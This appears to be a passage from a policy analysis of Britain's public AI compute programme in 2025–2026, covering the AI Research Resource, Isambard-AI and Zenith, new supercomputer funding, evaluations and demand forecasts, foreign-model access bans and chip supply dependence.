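Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries, worried mainly about "value capture", in which taxpayers buy the compute and private companies keep the proceeds. This can happen when a company trains a commercial product on a public machine, and also when the state buys the machine, since much of the price goes to a dominant chipmaker such as Nvidia. Davies and Vipra suggested that users might have to publish their findings and share their trained models, though users could still sell what they built. They also wanted independent bodies, with members from outside the large technology companies, to oversee the allocation of compute.

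The roadmap addresses part of this. It promises a range of suppliers and some capacity for new kinds of chip, and the Sovereign AI Unit can invest in the companies it supports, which could give the public a share of any profits. But the roadmap sets no general conditions on the use of the AIRR. Ministers could reply that start-ups would avoid the AIRR if they had to give away their models in return, and Davies and Vipra accept that overly strict terms would deter valuable work. But a requirement limited to large free allocations would probably deter few people. Davies and Vipra's interviewees reported that most researchers and start-ups need only small groups of GPUs, which fits poorly with DSIT's stated preference for "big bets over small wins".

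The trade body techUK had two complaints, and the government met one of them. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published in May, said that Clifford's plan neglected science outside AI and did not mention the exascale programme. This was slightly unfair, since Clifford had urged ministers to settle the exascale question, though he had offered no plan for it. The government met this complaint four weeks later with the Edinburgh money. The second complaint was about delivery. After the roadmap appeared, techUK (2025) welcomed its funding and timetable but said it lacked detail on how the government would carry it out, which techUK found surprising in a roadmap. It also found no plan for securing a reliable supply of chips, a gap it had already pointed out in May. DSIT's preference for several suppliers helps if one of them fails or raises its prices,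 but not in a general shortage. techUK also wanted more government help with access to commercial cloud, which would benefit the industry it represents.

The Tony Blair Institute thought the obstacles were more physical. In its July report, Keegan McBride called the state of British AI infrastructure "dire" and judged the 6GW target unlikely to be met at the current pace of construction, according to Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025). He blamed planning delays, the grid and the price of industrial energy, and proposed planning reform, new nuclear plants and a delivery group modelled on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The Growth Zones were meant to deal with planning and grid delays, but by themselves they do little to lower the price of electricity, and new reactors are very unlikely to be running by 2030.

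McBride also argued that the UK lacked the money, land and energy to compete in training frontier models and should concentrate on using AI widely. Two years earlier, the same institute had wanted the state to lead the development of sovereign models similar to ChatGPT. Its new position was close to the government's target, under which the state would pay for a good research service and leave frontier models to private companies.

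## 2026: results, demand and dependence on foreign technology

In 2026 the AI Research Resource grew only slightly and became nearly full. In April Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, the same as in July 2025.

The first expansion was in Cambridge. In January ministers promised £36 million to increase capacity there sixfold by the spring, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The new machine, Zenith, officially opened in June. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* describes it as an upgraded Dawn with AMD GPUs, so Cambridge again bought from a rival of Nvidia, this time AMD rather than Intel. The University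 of Cambridge's *DSIT minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer* says the design lets simulation and AI researchers use the same machine. Coveney and Highfield had complained in 2024 that simulation researchers were being kept away from Isambard-AI.

The AIRR is still far short of its target of 420 AI exaFLOPS. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial online map, lists 22 exaflops across the two facilities with published figures. Zenith probably adds about 5, assuming it cost as much per exaflop as Sunrise, a £45 million AMD machine for fusion research at Culham. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* gives Sunrise's capacity as 6.74 exaflops. On this estimate, the AIRR has reached about 7% of its target. Steady growth towards the target from 21 exaflops in mid-2025 would have brought it to 38 a year later.

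Ministers planned for uneven growth, with most of the money coming after 2027. In January DSIT said it had earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, and in June it announced a large machine that is supposed to provide much of the remaining capacity.

### Two machines, £750 million each

On 8 June 2026 ministers promised £750 million for a new national AI supercomputer, the same sum they had given Edinburgh for one a year earlier. The two machines are separate but easily confused. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026), an article for a telecoms trade site, placed the new one in Edinburgh.

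The new machine and the Edinburgh machine are almost certainly separate. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, the new machine will combine several kinds of chip, go live in 2030 and join Isambard-AI in the AIRR. The Edinburgh machine is outside the AIRR and should open about two years earlier. Builders were already working on its site in 2026.

The £750 million for the AI machine is probably not extra money, because the Compute Roadmap had already set aside about that much for AI compute from 2027. The June announcement seems to give the AIRR's second phase a name and a date. The other sums announced that day also overlap. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan that includes the £750 million. Of that £750 million, £400 million is for chips, including £150 million for novel ones. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5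 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) reported that Keir Starmer had announced the £400 million separately earlier the same day.

The 2030 deadline is a bigger worry than the accounting. Isambard-AI opened about a year late, and a similar delay would push most of the twentyfold increase past 2030.

The Edinburgh supercomputer has already been delayed. On 22 September Narayan signed the beam that completed the building's steel frame, and EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) gave early 2028 as the expected opening date. Mark Parsons had expected it to open in the summer of 2027, so the gap between ARCHER2's planned closure and the new machine's opening would grow to more than a year.

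Unlike its predecessor, the project survived a change of government. The UK government's web page for the *UK AI Hardware Plan* now labels the plan as a product of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Labour stayed in power, but responsibility for the AIRR passed from DSIT to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and by September Narayan was in the cabinet as minister for AI.

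### What the evaluation measured

In November 2026 BIST published an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics of the AIRR's set-up and first months of operation. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and judged the first stage a success. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. In a survey of users, the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of the user base said that access had led to innovations, new products or new services.

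The two-fifths figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. "Innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a new laboratory method to something on sale, and the respondents had received free computing time and may well want more. The government calls the study a baseline evaluation, and it is probably best read as a starting point for measuring later results.

The most direct evidence of what these users would have done without the AIRR comes from a different survey, in May 2026, in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work that would have been impossible without free access. The Bloomberg column *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) cites the figure in defence of the machine. The figure supports free compute, but it doesn't show that the state should own the computer, because many of the 87% might have managed just as well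 with a voucher for the same number of free hours on a commercial cloud.

Salmon mentions no comparison with cloud prices in the evaluation, but a rough one is possible. Isambard-AI's designers put the cost of building and running it for five or six years at over £300 million. At 90% use it supplies about 43 million GPU-hours a year, so each GPU-hour costs the state at least £1.15 to £1.40. A cloud company would be cheaper only if it charged less than that for a similar chip with equally fast connections. Small jobs don't need the fast connections, so cloud is more likely to be cheaper for them than for training large models.

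A companion report estimates that the country's AI compute investments will return about £6 for every £1 of public spending. That is at the low end of the forecasts that the 2023 panel cited for research supercomputers, which work out at between £6 and £20. The estimate must still be mostly a forecast, because when the report came out, Isambard-AI had been in regular use for only about fifteen months and the two £750 million machines did not exist. Olson describes Oxford researchers training AI to help design personalised cancer vaccines, and a group at Imperial College London using NHS data to build a model that could detect Alzheimer's from an early blood test. If either project succeeds, the benefits will be large but years away, and how much credit the computer deserves will be a matter of judgement.

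The government commissioned all of this work. London Economics, which evaluated the AIRR, also helped the consultancy Technopolis study future demand, according to the questionnaire for the two firms' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*. Findings of a successful first phase and a steep rise in demand would both help a department that wants a bigger budget, which is a reason to check the numbers. Departments routinely hire consultants to evaluate their own programmes, though, and that doesn't make the findings wrong.

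### A full machine and a doubtful forecast

Isambard-AI had supported about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users by its first anniversary, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Olson reports that it runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a little left free to keep queues short, and that for some projects people have asked for ten times the computing time available.

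London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but that signs of constraint were starting to appear. It linked these to new allocations, especially those for Sovereign AI (formerly the Sovereign AI Unit). High use is limited evidence of how much more capacity the country should buy, because people ask for more of anything that is free. Olson asked Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the centre, about charging a fee. He replied that some socially valuable projects would then lose out. A small charge for companies, which use about a quarter of the machine's time, would avoid most of that problem and show how much they value access.

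Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the Top500 ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, because other owners installed faster machines. The ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, not AI performance. Zenith appeared in June as two systems, at 67th and 68th, according to Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems*.

Technopolis forecasts much faster growth. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chips, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, about a thirtyfold increase in five years.

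Even the estimate for today, 33 billion H100-hours a year, is hard to believe as a measure of computing now done in Britain. That many hours would keep about 3.8 million H100s running constantly. On the unofficial map of public compute, the American frontier data centres tracked by the research group Epoch AI total the equivalent of 4.1 million. Isambard-AI's site has 5 megawatts for 5,448 chips, and at that rate 3.8 million chips would need about 3.5 gigawatts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* put Britain's total computing capacity at about 1.8 gigawatts in 2025. Unmet demand, or demand that British users meet by renting machines abroad, could explain some of this very large gap.

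The estimate also clashes with Technopolis's finding that national facilities meet around 15% of demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million, so meeting that share would take about a hundred machines of its size. The two figures probably measure different things, with the 15% describing how survey respondents get their compute and the 33 billion hours coming from a separate model. Technopolis warns that its survey is likely to over-represent users of national facilities, so 15% may be too high even as a share of users.

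The 2031 figure would require about 126 million H100s running all year. If the same work takes a quarter of the power by 2030, as Matt Clifford assumes, it would need about 29 gigawatts, nearly five times the AI data centre capacity that DSIT said the country would need by then. Demand for AI compute is clearly growing fast, but these numbers are a poor basis for deciding the size of a public machine.

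Technopolis's finding about who will want compute is more useful. Technopolis looked at five years of research papers and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by over 200%. A paper that mentions AI may have used very little compute, so the growth doesn't show how much compute researchers will need. But it does suggest that many new users will need small amounts of computing time and a good deal of help, which is roughly what Davies and Vipra heard in their interviews.

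### Losing access to a model

Olson writes that the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models in June 2026. The University of Bristol says British companies had begun building on a frontier model and lost access to it overnight, which it calls "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". It argues that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". The university has a stake in this argument because it wants money for a bigger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI, where it has secured ten times as much power.

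But the event did change the argument. In 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague could only warn that a foreign supplier might cut Britain off. Now an allied government had briefly cut Britain off from a product that companies were already using.

A supercomputer alone doesn't solve this problem, because the companies had lost access to a model and somebody has to build a replacement. Cosine, a start-up, is attempting this on Isambard-AI, where it is training a language model partly on British data. It plans to offer the model early in 2027 to banks, phone companies, weapons manufacturers and other closely regulated businesses. A bank could run the model on its own servers, keep its data in-house and switch to it if an American company withdrew its service.

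McIntosh-Smith accepts that Britain can't match the American companies' computers but says, "You can still build something that's good enough". Olson agrees, and gives the example of a bank that wants to summarise internal reports and has little reason to pay for a model that can solve advanced mathematics. Isambard-AI has enough computing power to train a simpler model. If a single project had companies' quarter of the machine for a year, and the chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed, it could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, some 170 times the 10^23 threshold DSIT used in its evidence paper for counting large models. No single company will get all of that quarter, but a serious model could be trained with much less.

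The result would probably be good enough to replace a model used for summarising reports, but it would not help a company that had lost a frontier model it chose because weaker ones failed at its task.

Companies also have a cheaper fallback in Chinese models, which they can already download and run on their own machines, where nobody can switch them off. Olson raises this objection and answers that with a domestic model the bank gets a say in what it learns to do, and that the same public investment pays for the cancer research. Both points are fair, but neither is about access. A downloaded model protects against a ban like the one in June about as well as Cosine's does. The better argument for the British model is trust, since a weapons manufacturer may not want to depend on a model trained in China.

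### Losing the supply of chips

A domestic model would still depend on foreign chips. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, Dawn uses Intel's and Zenith uses AMD's. All three companies are American, so having three suppliers does not protect Britain from an American export ban. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Olson takes this chain as evidence that sovereignty is a matter of degree, since even the United States is not self-sufficient. That is true, but Britain has nothing comparable to the bargaining power that Nvidia gives the United States.

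The AI Hardware Plan, published on 8 June, before the restriction on Anthropic's models, is an attempt to change this. Its main idea dates from a ministerial letter of November 2025, in which the UK government (2025) offered to be a "first customer" for British AI chips, with up to £100 million. The plan raised the sum to £150 million. Under an advance market commitment of this kind, the buyer promises to buy a product that is not yet ready if it meets an agreed standard. The promise helps a young company raise money from investors, and the state pays nothing if the chip fails.

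Other public money goes into the companies themselves. The state-owned British Business Bank will put up to £150 million into a fund, led by the Silicon Valley investors Playground Global, for British hardware companies. Sovereign AI has invested in OLIX, a chip designer founded in 2024 that had already raised $220 million. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* justifies this investment mainly by growth, arguing that a 5% share of a trillion-dollar market would bring the country $50 billion in revenue.

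This is a reasonable bet as industrial policy, but for at least the rest of the decade it offers weak protection against losing access to chips. The University of Bristol says the £150 million is for inference chips, so British chips might keep a fallback model running but would not train its successor. A British designer will also normally need a manufacturer such as TSMC, as Nvidia does. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) doesn't promise self-sufficiency. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote of "working with trusted partners to ensure resilience, access and long-term economic security".

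For now, the most practical protection against a ban on new chips is the hardware the state already owns. Isambard-AI could keep training and running models until it wore out or needed parts that nobody in Britain could supply. Its designers planned for it to last five or six years, so this protection will be running out around the time the next AI machine is due.

### Deciding what the computers are for

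Public compute gives Britain the most independence in choosing projects. UKRI decides who can use Isambard-AI. According to McIntosh-Smith, applications are ranked by quality and checked against the government's priorities. About three-quarters of the time goes to academic research. No foreign company can overrule these decisions, and a commercial data centre would be very unlikely to give universities three-quarters of its capacity for free.

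But this control comes from paying for the computing time. If BIST rents cloud capacity and UKRI allocates it, the state has the same control over which projects use it for as long as the contract lasts.

Control over compute also means refusing some requests for it. London Economics had found enough capacity for everyone during its study, so ministers could support start-ups, universities and safety testing without choosing between them. Isambard-AI is now more than 90% full and Sovereign AI has a guaranteed allocation, so extra hours for a start-up will increasingly reduce the time available for other users' research.
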